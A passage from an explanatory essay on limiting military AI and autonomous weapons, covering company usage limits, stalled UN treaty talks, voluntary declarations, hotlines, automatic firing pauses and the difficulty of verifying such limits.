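A military planner can't rely on software that might refuse an order halfway through a mission, but a manufacturer that believes its product will misidentify people has good reason not to sell it for choosing whom to kill. Testing could settle much of the factual disagreement by measuring how often a model misidentifies targets, though it would leave open who decides how many mistakes are too many.

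"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it may sound. American law does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the directive that restricts them is a policy the Pentagon is rewriting. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum went further and barred companies from disabling AI models that the military has already deployed.

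Limits set by one company are fragile because the customer can switch suppliers. They can also leave much of the danger uncovered. The Iran war began the day after Hegseth's deadline, and Claude was part of the Maven system that helped plan it. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare allowed this use because people approved the targets, so the ban would not have saved the school in Minab.

### Fourteen years of talks

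Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted them to begin negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026. Their best chance to start was the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November.

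Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which retells a report in the Guardian. The conference instead decided that countries will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, and that agreement may contain no legal obligations.

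Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed the United States as well. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

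The CCW's rules make them slower. Any of its 128 members can block a decision. Even if each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be only

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

Russia argues that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that no new treaty is needed. China says it supports a ban, but only on what it calls "unacceptable" weapons, which no one can stop once they have started and which can't tell one target from another. An army would have little reason to want such a weapon, so China could sign the ban and keep almost everything it is building.

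The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia voting against and China abstaining. That resolution and the ones that followed show broad support for rules, but they are not binding. The United States voted for the first resolution but against one in 2025.

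Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would still pressure arms makers and smaller armies, but it would not slow combat between the forces most likely to fight at machine speed.

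### Promises without inspectors

The United States tried a voluntary approach in February 2023 with its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. More than 50 governments have since endorsed it, though neither China nor Russia has. Governments that endorse it promise to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration doesn't ban any weapons or give anyone the right to check whether governments comply.

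The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed later that year did not.

After President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that the leaders had affirmed the need for people to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, but Russia has not joined them.

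The Lima statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, and it was easy to agree to because neither leader wanted to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It covers only that decision. An AI system could still judge whether a radar signal is a missile, advise the president, or control the conventional weapons whose use starts the crisis. The statement includes no means of verification, but it makes it slightly harder for either government to justify giving a machine the launch decision.

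### Hotlines, pauses and forbidden targets

Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours during the Cuban missile crisis, so the two governments set up a direct link in 1963. After a clash between automated ships, leaders could use a hotline to agree that it was an accident before either of them orders another attack. But a hotline can't stop the first exchange. If ten shots fired in reply to one another take 11 minutes, as in the earlier example, the leaders may still be waiting for an interpreter when the firing ends.

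A direct line between commanders is quicker. In February 2018 a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American-backed position in Syria. American officers called their Russian counterparts on a line the two militaries kept to avoid accidents, and the Russians said they had no troops there. American aircraft and artillery then killed dozens of the attackers, possibly more, and neither government escalated further. The call didn't prevent the fight, but because of it the Americans knew before they fired that they would not be attacking the Russian army.

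A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and China declined. Hotlines are cheap enough to be worth having anyway, but governments should not count on getting an answer.

An automatic pause would act faster than a phone call. No one could impose one on two navies, as the futures exchange did on its traders in 2010, but a single navy could achieve much of the same effect alone. It could let its software shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require an officer's approval to fire at the ship that launched them. Because that navy would never fire back automatically, its value in the formula for a flash war would be zero. That makes *a* × *b* zero whatever the other navy does, so the exchange of fire would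 die out.

This restraint is a disadvantage if the attack is real. If the officer takes two minutes to approve return fire and the enemy ship launches a salvo every 30 seconds, the enemy fires about four more salvos in that time. The other side's software also has to distinguish an interceptor from an attack. Even so, this is probably the most useful single limit a navy could adopt against accidental escalation, and it requires no treaty.

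Governments could also promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems, including by hacking them. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and several Chinese and American colleagues have argued for such restraint. It would address the danger that a country mistakes spying on its early-warning network for the start of a nuclear attack.

Such a promise is hard to keep in a conventional war. The satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also help it detect conventional missiles, so an enemy firing those missiles has a strong reason to blind the satellites. Putting nuclear and conventional warnings on separate systems would reduce that temptation, but it would take many years and a lot of money. A promise not to hack these systems is also hard to verify. A government that finds an intruder in its network has probably caught someone breaking the promise, but if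 it finds nothing, it can't tell whether the network is clean or the intruder is well hidden.

### Who would keep a limit that others can break?

The main objection to all of these limits is that nobody can verify them, and a country that keeps them while its enemy doesn't may lose a war. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show whether a ship's gun needs a person's approval to fire. A sailor can change that setting in a second. Even if an inspector read all of the gun's software, the navy could change it the next day. Navies would also refuse to show an enemy the exact rules its missiles would have to evade.

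Experience with landmines supports the second half of the objection. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all gave up anti-personnel mines by treaty, while Russia did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five decided they could no longer accept the restriction, and had left the treaty by early 2026. Autonomous weapons could be harder to give up, because a slow defence may fail in the first minute.

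Limits on how autonomous systems behave are easier to check than limits on their software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships and aircraft to keep their distance, avoid mock attacks and signal before dangerous manoeuvres. Each navy could see whether the other complied, and officers from both met every year to review violations. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Two navies might agree, for example, to keep armed drones at least 20 km from each other's ships in peacetime, which each could check without knowing how the other's drones work.

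Governments have a reason to accept limits despite the disadvantages, because they also fear losing control of their own forces. In 2003, during the war with Iraq, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without permission because Patriot had killed three coalition airmen. It did so without a treaty or any promise from Iraq. President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, also without any promise from the Soviet Union.

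Whether a limit is worth keeping alone depends on how likely an accident is. Suppose dropping it would save a navy 0.1 ships on average in a crisis, but add a 1-in-200 chance of an accidental war that costs 50 ships. The expected loss from the accident is

50 / 200 = 0.25 ships

so the navy does better to keep the limit, even if its rival has none. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected loss falls to 0.05 ships and dropping the limit looks sensible. Nobody knows the true figure, because no flash war has happened, and an admiral who has just lost a ship will probably give more weight to the danger that is already visible.

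The fear of losing control also protects a country's own forces better than it protects anyone else. It gives a navy good reason to hold back its return fire in a tense strait, but gives an air force much less reason to spend another hour checking a target list in a war its country has already chosen to fight.
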